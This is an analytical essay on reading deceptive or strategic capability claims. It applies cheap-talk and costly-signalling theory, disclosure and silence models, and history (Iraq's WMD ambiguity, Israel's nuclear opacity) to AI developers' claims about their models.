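The inspectors left at the end of 1998, and Iraq did not let them return until late 2002. Saddam's main aim was to end the sanctions, and for that he needed to look disarmed. But he also feared Iran. According to a summary by George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him, Saddam said in June 2004 that Iran was "the major factor" in his refusal to readmit inspectors. He worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react, according to the summary, which is quoted in The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*. HeraldNet's *FBI notes* reports that he thought Iraq could absorb another American strike.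 He admitted misjudging President Bush's intentions. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no militarily significant stocks of weapons of mass destruction.

If Saddam's account is true, a confidential inspection would not have solved his problem. He wanted to keep the inspectors' conclusion from Iran, and the UN could hardly have lifted the sanctions without revealing it. Deterrence and arms limitation conflict in this way whenever a state has an enemy outside the agreement, because proof of compliance also shows the enemy which weapons the state lacks. Two governments that agreed to limit their most dangerous AI systems could face the same difficulty with a third. Bringing the third government into the agreement would help, as would another way to deter it.

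Accounts differ on how deliberate Iraq's bluff was. The strongest version comes from the FBI, which says Saddam misled the world into believing he had the weapons in the months before the war. Reuters' *Saddam's Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*, drawing on the same interrogations, reported more mildly that he "left open the possibility" that he had them. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, Duelfer described a policy of deliberate ambiguity meant mainly to deter Iran. His team found that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether the weapons existed. Strategic ambiguity, or deliberately leaving others unsure whether one has a capability, need not end in war, as Israel's long silence about nuclear weapons suggests.

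The FBI's version doesn't fit the last months before the war well. Iraq was publicly denying that it had the weapons, and it had let the inspectors back in. PBS (2004) reported that Duelfer called the inspectors' return a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles. A government that wanted everyone to believe in its weapons would be unlikely to let inspectors look for them. The ambiguity account fits the years from 1998 to 2002 better.

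Some of the obstruction may have had nothing to do with weapons. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) cites an officer who said that after 1995 Iraq blocked inspectors only when it saw a direct threat to Saddam. The officer is unnamed and the article is openly hostile to Duelfer, but the explanation is plausible. Saddam told the FBI that he never used the telephone and constantly moved between houses to evade his enemies, so he would have wanted to keep strangers out of his palaces even if there were no weapons inside.

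There is strong evidence that Iraq concealed weapons until 1995 and had no significant stocks in 2003. The evidence that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran is weaker, because much of it comes from what prisoners said afterwards. The Survey Group found no written plan for reviving the weapons programmes, and it warned that many detainees feared prosecution and tried to shift blame. Saddam also had a reason to describe a disastrous mistake as a strategy. A former official quoted in The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* accepted that Saddam had been bluffing chiefly to deter Iran, but complained that he "doesn't reveal that much".

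Before the 2003 war, many Western officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Fear of Iran or of assassination could have produced the same behaviour. An analyst who considered these explanations should have treated the obstruction as weaker evidence of weapons, though Iraq's record of lying was still a good reason not to take its denials on trust.

### China and the United States

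In the AI rivalry between China and the United States, the motives for deception are much better documented than any actual deception. Looking strong may deter the other side and attract partners, and both governments openly say they lead in AI or intend to. The American-led controls on exports of advanced chips to China are also public.

That China gains from appearing to be behind can only be inferred. The motive is plausible, because an American official who thinks Chinese AI is weak has less reason to tighten the controls. But appearing strong could also help China. If a Chinese company builds an excellent model without the best chips, some Americans will conclude that the controls are useless and should go. China might therefore prefer to boast about its models while being modest about its chips, much as the Soviet Union published flattering growth figures alongside an implausibly small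 defence budget.

Yoder describes a change in China's general approach from "hide capabilities and bide time" to "striving for achievement". His evidence is about how openly China presses its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea, not about its capabilities. This is a reason not to assume that China always hides its strength, but it is not evidence that China now exaggerates its AI.

American speakers also have conflicting motives. The government gains if the United States appears to lead, while companies and officials who want subsidies, contracts or lighter regulation gain if China appears close behind or about to overtake. The congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024, but it would be an inference to say that anyone exaggerated China's progress to win such spending, and it would need evidence about the particular person or company.

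How much to discount an estimate of China's lag depends on who made it and for whom. If a company tells Congress that China is about to overtake it and tells investors that its lead is secure, at least one of those statements deserves less weight. Both may be public, but having a second audience will restrain the company only if someone compares the two statements.

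## Asking what the claim would cost a liar

A speaker's motives suggest which way a claim may be wrong, but not how much of it to believe. To judge that, the listener can ask what the speaker would lose if the claim were false. If the speaker would lose nothing, such claims may become much less informative once speakers notice. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes online job platforms where workers could state how many hours a week they had for new work, free of charge. At first this helped employers, because workers who reported plenty of time were more likely to sign contracts. But researchers later found that 88.6% of workers had marked themselves as available for at least 30 hours, however busy they were. These workers accepted barely more invitations than the rest.

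### How much cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk can be informative, because a speaker and a listener often want partly the same thing. A developer may want a customer to think its model is somewhat better than it is, but not to rely on it for work it can't do. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a speaker can convey in such a case.

In the standard version of their model, a system's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer knows it and the customer has to estimate it. The customer's loss is the square of the gap between the estimate and the truth, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The developer's loss works the same way, except that its ideal estimate is higher than the truth by a fixed amount, *b*, called its bias. If *b* is 0.05 and the system's capability is 0.50, the developer wants the customer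 to estimate 0.55.

The customer can't fix this by subtracting 0.05 from whatever the developer says. A developer at 0.50 would then claim 0.60, the customer would subtract more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. Only a few broad claims remain informative, such as "weak", "fair" and "strong", each covering a range of capabilities. The customer's best estimate is the middle of the range for the claim they hear.

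The model also fixes where one range ends and the next begins. Suppose a lower range runs from *x* to *y* and the next from *y* to *z*. A developer exactly at *y* must be indifferent between the two claims. If it preferred the higher one, developers just below it would make the higher claim too, and the boundary would move. Its ideal estimate, *y* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, (*x* + *y*)/2 and (*y* + *z*)/2:

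*y* + *b* = (*x* + 2*y* + *z*)/4, which rearranges to *z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*

Each range is therefore 4*b* wider than the one below it. With a bias of 1/20, that is 0.2. If the lowest range has width *w*, three ranges fill the scale when *w* + (*w* + 0.2) + (*w* + 0.4) = 1, so *w* is about 0.13. A fourth range won't fit, because the upper three alone would take up more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

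| Claim | True capability | Width of range | Customer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Fair" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| "Strong" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

When a developer wants to look stronger than it is, its highest claim is the vaguest. Developers at 0.50 and 0.99 both say "strong", while "weak" narrows the capability to about an eighth of the scale. When a developer wants to look weaker than it is, the cut points move to 0.53 and 0.87, and "weak" covers more than half the scale. A regulator should therefore read "weak" from a developer near a capability threshold as loosely as an investor reads "strong" from one that is raising money.

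Even these vague claims reduce the customer's average squared error from 0.083, with no claim at all, to 0.016. But the benefit shrinks as the bias grows, and eventually disappears. With two ranges, the upper one must be wider than the lower one by 4*b*. Once *b* reaches 1/4, that difference takes up the whole scale and leaves no room for a lower range, so every developer makes the same claim and the customer learns nothing.

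A bias of 1/20 allows at most three messages, and the two sides may not manage even that. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT, points out that a listener who expects empty talk can ignore it, which leaves the speaker no reason to say anything meaningful. The limit of 1/4 applies only to a single statement. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, show that several rounds of talk can convey some information up to a bias of about 0.35. But those rounds depend on a shared lottery that decides whether the conversation continues, so they are not much like a press conference. Above a bias of 1/2, even a neutral go-between can't help the speaker convey anything.

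A speaker that wants to look as strong as possible whatever the truth is, like state B in Fearon's bargaining example, can't make a general boast credible. It may still be able to make a credible comparison. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two products and doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The buyer can therefore believe the seller about which product is better, and this information raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. By the same reasoning, a developer that says its model is better at programming than at chemistry may deserve more belief than one that calls its model excellent at both. But if the developer earns even slightly more from programmers, it has a reason to say the model is better at programming whether or not that is true.

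### When a cost makes a claim believable

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how a demanding act can convince people when words can't, using education as the example. Spence assumed that education did not make workers more productive, but that able people found it easier to complete. Employers could then treat a qualification as evidence of ability, because a less able person would not have found it worth the effort.

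An act is good evidence that a speaker is strong if it would cost a weak speaker more than they would gain by being believed strong, but would cost a strong speaker less than that. In an invented example, a developer gains $12 million if customers believe its model is strong, and it promises refunds whenever the model fails. Refunds cost $1 million a month if the model is strong and $3 million if it is weak. A developer with a weak model would still make a three-month promise, since it would pay $9 million to gain $12 million, but it wouldn't make a six-month promise, which would cost $18 million. It loses money on any promise longer than four months, while a developer with a strong model comes out ahead on any promise shorter than twelve, so customers can tell the two apart by a promise of between four and twelve months.

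If the same developer is about to sell shares and stands to gain $60 million, it will gladly pay for six months of refunds even if its model is weak. The promise would have to last more than 20 months to prove anything. An act that was convincing from a small company may therefore prove little when far more money depends on it. Advertising costs the same whether the developer's model is strong or weak, so spending $3 million a month on it won't show which kind of model the developer has, however long the campaign lasts, unless strong and weak developers also gain different amounts.

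*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and checkable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Penalties for false statements can move what a speaker says away from cheap talk.

### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, brought the idea into the study of war and distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie its hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish it for breaking. It bears the first cost whatever happens next, but the second only if it backs down.

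*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals into four types, based on when the speaker incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the speaker does later.

| Mechanism | When the speaker pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a nuclear base to show commitment to an ally |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Running and guarding the base for years |
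| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon |

Real acts usually combine these kinds of costs. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, President Kennedy blockaded Cuba and warned that the effort could last many months, which committed the United States to installment costs. He also evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war but did little to help the United States win one. The hospital report reached Khrushchev just before he proposed a settlement, but he had also heard that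 American forces were on higher alert and that an invasion might be close, so nobody can say how much the report influenced him.

To test the mechanisms separately, Quek ran four online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned participants to one of the four mechanisms and told them that the signal's cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely X was to carry out its threat.

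| Mechanism | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Small costs made the threat significantly more believable only when they were reducible. With the other mechanisms, the threat was on average slightly less believable at a cost of 2 than at 0, although the drop could be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal that the speaker can't afford a bigger one. High installment costs did not make the threat clearly more believable than one with no cost, perhaps because people doubt that a government will keep paying.

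Even when the threat cost nothing, its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments. The wording alone seems to have moved ratings by more than a point, which is more than most of the costs did, so it is safer to compare costs within a mechanism than to compare one mechanism with another. The participants also had nothing at stake. In earlier games that Quek ran with incentives, speakers who were more willing to fight were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents were no more likely to give way when speakers sank them. Listeners evidently don't always draw the conclusion that signalling theory predicts.

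### Using these ideas on AI

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). A government or company can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, and sink costs by building test facilities. It takes on installment costs if it agrees to keep verifying its systems or to account for the chips in its data centres. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is CSET's example of a reducible cost, since it may pay for itself later.

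CSET examined signals about military AI and autonomous weapons, American promotion of "democratic AI" that respects civil liberties and privacy, and companies' decisions about releasing large language models. It found that signals can have unintended costs. American statements about democratic AI may alienate partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Companies may also see the costs differently from governments, and officials may misread signals from a technical field they don't know well. Openness makes signals clearer but can conflict with privacy and security. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that a government must decide whether to reveal an AI capability, how, and through which channels.

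CSET defines a costly signal as one where the speaker loses something if it breaks its word. That fits tying hands, but it is a little too narrow for sunk costs, which are also on CSET's list and which a speaker bears even if it keeps its word.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same four mechanisms to the harder problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If rivals don't believe this, they might attack before the United States gets such a system.

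Sunk costs work badly here because they fail Spence's condition. A peaceful United States would accept them to avoid an attack, but an aggressive one would accept even higher costs, because it would also gain time to dominate everyone later. Installment costs have the same weakness. Tying hands is little better, since American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a dominant United States might no longer care what other countries thought. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. The United States could, for example, place assets in escrow and recover them only if it kept its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and few assets are worth that much.

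Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders get replaced and power may change how they behave. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether such dominance is possible or whether the United States wants it. A smaller signal might then be enough to convince rivals that attacking isn't worth the risk. Even private diplomacy, which Patell and Guest call a standard example of cheap talk, would then provide some weak evidence. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives a reason why threats that are only cheap talk can also be informative. A state knows that making a threat may lead others to treat it as hostile, so it has some reason to threaten only when it is serious.

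Both CSET and Patell and Guest are mainly concerned with intentions. A capability claim is different because it is already true or false when the speaker makes it, so there is no promise to break. The nearest equivalent to breaking a promise is getting caught, so a developer can tie its hands only if someone is likely to check. It could create a reducible cost by depositing money that it gets back if independent testers reproduce its results.

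Patell and Guest do eventually discuss a claim about capability. The surest reassurance would be for the United States to have no system able to threaten its rivals. As with any AI agreement, rivals would also have to rule out secret systems. Costly signals help little with this, because a government can publicly limit one system at great expense while it trains another.

In *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, Reich (2022) notes that most research on costly signals has studied the will to fight rather than the strength to win. He argues that a state can show strength by deliberately fighting at a disadvantage. In July 1862, after a run of defeats in the American Civil War, President Lincoln proposed to free the slaves in Confederate territory. His secretary of state, William Seward, warned that Britain and France would see this as desperation. Lincoln waited for a victory, delaying a measure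 that would have hurt his enemy. In Reich's model, this kind of restraint is convincing if a strong state can still fight well without the measure and a weak one can't.

The history supports only part of the argument. British newspapers mocked the proclamation as "Lincoln's last card" even after the victory, so observers did read a drastic measure as weakness, but waiting for the victory did not obviously change their minds. The idea is still useful for testing AI claims. A developer with a strong model should be able to let sceptics choose the tasks, use their own harness and limit the computing power, while one with a weaker model would lose much more by accepting those terms.

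### What developers' acts prove

The table ranks seven acts by how much it would cost a weaker developer to use them to look strong. The ranking applies Spence's condition by judgement, not measurement. "Open weights" means publishing the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, so that anyone with suitable computers can run it.

| Act | Cost of faking strength | What a weaker developer could fake | What the act leaves unproved |
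|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Almost none, unless a false statement brings a penalty | Anything that outsiders can't check | Whether the system works at all |
| Delayed release | Low if the model would have sold badly | Caution, when the model is disappointing or unfinished | Whether the model is dangerous, or better than those on sale |
| Staged demonstration | Low | Reliability, by rehearsing the task, showing the best of many attempts or hiding human help | How often the model succeeds, and whether it can do tasks the audience chooses |
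| Data-centre spending | High, but about the same for strong and weak developers | Scale, by announcing sums that it never spends | How good the models trained there are |
| Independent testing | Low if the developer knows the questions, high if the tester keeps them secret | A high score, by training the model on the test questions | Performance on other tasks, and whether customers get the version tested |
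| Paid public access | High, because disappointed customers leave | Popularity, by selling below cost, or quality, by secretly passing requests to a rival's model | What the model costs to run, and what the developer keeps for itself |
| Open weights | Very high, because anyone can test the model | Originality, by copying or renaming another developer's model | What the model cost, which chips trained it, and whether the developer has a better one |

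Open weights come last mainly because they are hard evidence. A listener who can run the model can test it directly, without inferring its quality from what the developer gave up by publishing it. Paid access works more like education in Spence's model. Each new customer might discover that the product is bad, so a developer with a weak model expects to lose more as it sells more widely. Customers can still be slow to notice rare failures, and a company that sells below cost may keep them for a while even if its product is bad.

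A delayed release alone is poor evidence that a model is powerful, because waiting costs a liar less than an honest developer. The better the model, the more revenue its developer loses by waiting, so a developer with nothing worth selling loses the least. A withheld model may still be as powerful as its developer says.

All seven acts are better evidence that a developer can do something than that it can't. A strong developer could publish the weights of an old model, sell a deliberately limited one or let testers do a poor job of elicitation. To support a developer's claim that it is weak, the listener needs an act by which a strong developer would lose more than it gains by looking weak. Giving up a large stock of advanced chips might qualify if the developer has no others hidden away, since the chips should be worth more to a developer that can use them well.

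### Whether spending shows capability

Data-centre spending is the most expensive act in the table for many developers, but it may show that a developer is wealthy or confident rather than that it has a good model.

Spending can separate developers with strong models from those with weak ones even if both pay the same amount, as long as they gain different amounts from it. In the earlier example with two audiences, convincing investors that a model was strong was worth $50 million to the developer if the model was strong and $10 million if it was weak. Suppose convincing them requires a data centre that costs $30 million. A developer with a strong model comes out $20 million ahead, while one with a weak model would lose $20 million and so won't build it. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies a related result from Austen-Smith and Banks, that a speaker who can visibly waste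 money may be able to convey more than one who can only talk.

Small changes to the example undo this. The owner of a data centre can lease it to other companies. If the developer with a weak model can get $25 million back that way, it risks only $5 million to gain $10 million, so it builds. A large company with a weak model might build even without tenants. If its other businesses would gain $25 million from its reputation in AI, its total gain is $35 million for the $30 million it spends. A small laboratory with an excellent model may be unable to raise $30 million, so its failure to spend is weak evidence about its model.

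Confidence is harder to dismiss, because the people who approve the spending usually know more about the model than outsiders do. If they are risking their own money, their belief is some evidence that the model is strong. When Spence's condition holds, lying doesn't pay, but a developer that wrongly thinks its model is strong still expects the full $50 million and builds in good faith. The managers may also be betting on a future model, and a developer that has fallen behind may have the most reason to spend.

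The objection therefore holds when spending is used as evidence of what a developer's current model can do. Spending is much better evidence for a claim about resources. A developer that says it has a large data centre can show the building, the power supply and the chips, which are expensive to fake even for a rich company.

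## Reading silence and deliberate vagueness

A developer that finds lying too risky can still say nothing. Governments do the same when they refuse to confirm or deny that they have a weapon. How a listener should interpret such silence depends on whether the speaker had anything to reveal and on whether it wants to look strong or weak.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence can reveal what a speaker is withholding. They assumed that the speaker can prove its results at no cost and that listeners know it has them. *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding* (Jiang, 2023) illustrates the argument with firms whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The same scale can represent a developer's capability.

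If every developer kept its result private, listeners would estimate each result at the average, 0.5. Any developer above 0.5 would do better by publishing. Listeners would infer that the silent ones were below 0.5 and lower their estimate to 0.25. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now publish too, the estimate would fall to 0.125, and so on until almost everyone had published. Economists call this unravelling. Developers publish voluntarily because listeners assume that those who stay silent have the worst results.

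The argument weakens if publishing has a cost. Suppose the cost to a developer is equivalent to 0.1 on the same scale. Developers below 0.2 will then stay silent, because listeners will estimate them at 0.1 on average, and even a developer at 0.2 would be left with only 0.1 after publishing. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that everyone may still publish despite a cost if extreme results are fairly common or if the cost varies with the result.

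A bigger problem, which Ronald Dye analysed in 1985, is that listeners often don't know whether the speaker has a result. A developer with a bad result can pretend it never ran the test, and it usually can't be caught, because a developer that really didn't run the test can't prove it either.

Suppose a share *p* of developers have evidence of their capability and the rest have none. Those with evidence stay silent if their capability is below some cut-off, *t*. The silent group then contains the developers without evidence, whose average is 0.5, and the ones hiding a bad result, whose average is *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so the average of the whole silent group must equal *t*:

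*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*], which gives *t* = √(1 − *p*) / [1 + √(1 − *p*)]

If half of developers have evidence, the cut-off *t* is about 0.41. Out of 100 developers, 50 have no evidence and about 21 are hiding a result, and the average capability of those 71 is 0.41. If nine tenths have evidence, *t* falls to 0.24.

All this assumes that the developer wants to look strong. A developer that wants to look weak publishes its low results and hides its high ones, so the listener should raise their estimate when it says nothing. The cut-off between the results it publishes and those it hides is also the listener's best estimate of a silent developer's capability.

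| Developers that have evidence | Wants to look strong: silent below | Wants to look weak: silent above | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.59 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 90% |

A listener who misjudges a developer's motive will correct for its silence in the wrong direction. When nine tenths of developers have evidence, the same silence suggests a capability of 0.24 or 0.76, depending on what the developer wants people to think.

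Speakers can also hide part of a record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a fund whose investors don't know when it began trading. The fund can leave out bad early returns by pretending to have started later. A developer could similarly present its fifth attempt at a test as its first.

Speakers can also hide how old a result is. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models speakers who know something accurate about a changing world but differ in how recently they learned it. If proving the date takes any effort or money, only speakers with recent information prove it, and the rest stay silent. A score reported without a date or model version may therefore be old.

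### Missing scores and late documents

Developers usually launch a model with a table of its test scores. If a familiar test is missing, readers should ask how likely it is that the developer ran it. The developer almost certainly ran a cheap public test that it reported for its previous model, so leaving that test out suggests a poor score. Leaving out an expensive laboratory trial is weaker evidence, because the developer may never have run it. Readers also have to notice that a result is missing. If Anthropic had left the failed target out of its protein report, few would have noticed, because there is no standard list of proteins that everyone expects to see.

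A developer may also leave out a rival's results. In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics exam. OpenAI employees objected that the chart omitted o3-mini-high's score when it was allowed 64 attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer, although xAI had used that method for Grok 3. Readers could easily assume that no such score existed.

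Many developers also publish a model card or system card, a document that describes a model's tests, limits and risks. Several cards came late or not at all in 2025:

| Model | Released | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Model card in mid-April. Google had called the first release experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No separate system card. OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
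| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | Model card in August |

These gaps mean different things. OpenAI's explanation is plausible for a model that is no more capable than one the company has already documented, though it lets OpenAI decide which models qualify. Google's explanation is weaker, because people could already use the experimental version. xAI might not have finished testing Grok 4 by launch, or it might have finished and not written up the results. A late card is little help in determining which happened unless it gives the test dates.

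Missing scores can also suggest different things within a single launch. Developers want high scores in programming, so a missing programming score probably means a low one. But a high score on a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons could bring extra duties, so a missing result there is a reason to worry that the model did well or that nobody tested it.

A developer may stay silent for many innocent reasons. It may have found errors in the test, or nearly every model may now get full marks. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. Outside testers may not have finished. A developer with a fairly good result may also keep quiet because boasting would suggest that it has nothing better. Another may stay silent because it does not know what its audience wants to hear, a problem that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses.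 If an announcement will reach both investors and regulators, the developer may not know whether a high score will help it.

The simplest way to separate these explanations is to ask the developer whether it ran the test. If it says yes but won't give the result, it can no longer claim that it had nothing to publish, and its silence becomes much more informative unless it can explain the secrecy. If it says no, it has made a definite claim that a former employee or a later document could disprove. A law requiring developers to run tests and publish the results would remove the excuse of having nothing to publish. Anyone with access to the model can run public tests, so for those the listener may not need the developer's answer.

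### Israel's bargain

Israel's nuclear policy is the best-known case of deliberate silence about a capability. A state practises nuclear opacity when it has nuclear weapons, or most outsiders think it does, without officially acknowledging them. Israel's policy began with deception as well as silence. According to Hindustan Times' *Israel hammers Iran’s nuclear programme but won’t admit its own*, Israel told American officials that its reactor site at Dimona was a textile factory.

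Since 1965 Israel has promised that it will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is...* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) describes how Warnke, a Defense Department official, tried to find out what the word meant while negotiating the sale of Phantom jets to Israel in November 1968. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told him that in his personal view a country introduced nuclear weapons by testing one or publicly acknowledging it. Warnke thought that having all the physical parts was enough. President Johnson had told Warnke not to press the point, so each government kept its own definition in the letters that completed the sale.

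Under Rabin's definition, Israel could build as many bombs as it liked without breaking its promise. It had a nuclear device by 1967, according to the National Security Archive (2006).

In 1969 senior officials in the new Nixon administration wanted Israel to accept Warnke's definition and to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it would give up nuclear weapons. *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a State Department memorandum to Nixon, shows that American officials asked Rabin in July for an assurance that "not introduce" meant "not possess". But Nixon would not hold back the Phantoms, so they had no way to press him. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned that without pressure the United States would be joining "a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in a draft memorandum that July that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous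 as possession itself", and he came to think secrecy might be enough.

Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September 1969. Neither government has released a record of the conversation. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test a weapon, declare it or make it visible, and that Nixon stopped pressing her in return. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not sign the treaty. The White House ended the annual American visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, who still thought in May that the visits might resume. Members of the team that visited in 1969 had complained that Israel's restrictions prevented a full examination and that their own government didn't support a real inspection.

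By 1975 American intelligence was convinced that Israel had the bomb, but the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain. The United States was keeping its side of an agreement with Israel, though an outsider might have taken its reticence as a sign that the evidence was inconclusive. When a government says nothing about another country's capability, the listener should therefore check whether that government also gains from the silence.

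### What the silence gained and cost

The historian Avner Cohen, who edited the documents with Burr, argues in his 2010 book *The Worst-Kept Secret* that opacity once served Israel well but is now outdated. According to Ramberg's *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, Cohen accepts that the policy gave Israel a deterrent, freedom to develop its weapons and American cooperation, all without treaty obligations. He objects mainly to its effect on Israeli democracy. The parliament doesn't debate the programme, a military censor restricts what people can publish about it, and outside experts can't point out mistakes. Cohen wants a law that defines who controls the weapons and who supervises them, but he concedes that Israel could pass one without formally ending its silence.

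Ramberg, a former State Department official, thinks this concession undermines the case for change. If opacity has done little harm and openness might provoke Israel's neighbours, he sees no good reason to abandon opacity. Nabil Fahmy, a former Egyptian ambassador to the United States, agrees that a declaration would be dangerous but denies that the present arrangement is stable. In The Cairo Review's *The Worst-Kept Secret*, he argues that Israel's unequal position has driven other countries to seek nuclear weapons. He would welcome openness only as a step towards Israeli disarmament.

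The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 even though many people suspected it had the bomb. Ramberg reports that Israel put nuclear-capable missiles on alert during the war, and that this frightened the United States into sending conventional arms. If so, the hidden arsenal had more effect on an ally than on the attackers. Iraq, Libya and Syria later tried to get nuclear weapons despite Israel's silence. Ramberg thinks they would have tried harder, and other states would have tried too, if Israel had declared its arsenal, which is plausible but impossible to test.

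Opacity has hidden the size of Israel's arsenal much better than its existence. Cohen found estimates ranging from 60 to more than 400 bombs. The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (November 2026) reported a new estimate of about 90 warheads, the same as in 2021. Israel may have enough plutonium for 160 to 250, but it has probably kept some in reserve, and it has a limited number of missiles and aircraft to carry warheads. Anyone who assumed Israel had turned all its plutonium into bombs would overestimate the arsenal by a factor of about two or three.

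The bargain still holds, though it is under some strain. In May 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, 30 Democrats in Congress publicly demanded that the US government end its silence about Israel's nuclear weapons. In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a congressional hearing that most countries think Israel has nuclear weapons, but that American policy is not to discuss them in that way, according to Soha's *Hé lộ quy mô khổng lồ của kho vũ khí hạt nhân*. During the same war, an Israeli submarine that may be able to carry nuclear missiles surfaced off the coast. The army cleared a photograph of it for publication, so Israel can evidently remind its enemies of the arsenal without mentioning it.

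### Why an unarmed state may want to be doubted

Israel stays silent about the nuclear weapons that almost everyone thinks it has. A state without such weapons can also benefit from silence, as long as its rivals aren't sure whether it has them. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, ask whether the rivals might benefit as well.

Their model has two players. A is a big power with advanced weapons, and B is a small power that starts without them. B can pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. A can't see whether B has tried or succeeded, but inspectors can find out if B lets them in, and they never make mistakes. The game runs as follows:

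1. A may send B a tough or a conciliatory message.
2. B decides whether to start a programme, and learns whether it worked.
3. B admits inspectors or refuses them.
4. A decides whether to attack.

A may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which attacks even if B is armed, or an opportunist, which attacks if it thinks B is unarmed, but is deterred by an ordinary armed state. There is a small chance that B is "crazy", the model's term for a state that might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can count weapons but can't tell A whether B is crazy.

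This last detail stops the unravelling. If an armed B reveals its weapons to deter opportunists, A may take this as a sign that B is crazy and attack to prevent something worse. B therefore has a reason to stay quiet even when it is strong, so its silence doesn't show that it is weak.

Doubt protects an unarmed B. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opportunist would gain 2 by attacking an unarmed B and lose 8 by attacking an armed one. It will hold back if it thinks the chance that B is armed is above 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If half of all weapons programmes succeed, B is safe from this opportunist as long as A thinks there is more than a 40% chance that B started one. If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed B loses this protection and has a much stronger reason to start a programme. If it always does so, it will end up armed half the time, so inspections will have made an armed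 B more likely.

Whether inspections help or harm A depends largely on how expensive the weapons are compared with their value to B:

| Cost of weapons to B | What B does | Effect of inspections on A |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Doesn't try to get them, even if it can't hide being unarmed | Helpful, since doubt prevents nothing |
| Middling | Tries less often if it can hide behind doubt | Harmful, since they encourage B to arm |
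| Low | Probably tries in any case | Helpful to some opportunists, which learn when attacking is safe |

In the last two cases, hawks and doves gain nothing from inspections, because the results wouldn't change what they do. They only want B not to arm. An opportunist may therefore send the tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, while hawks and doves send the conciliatory one. The conciliatory message reassures B only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

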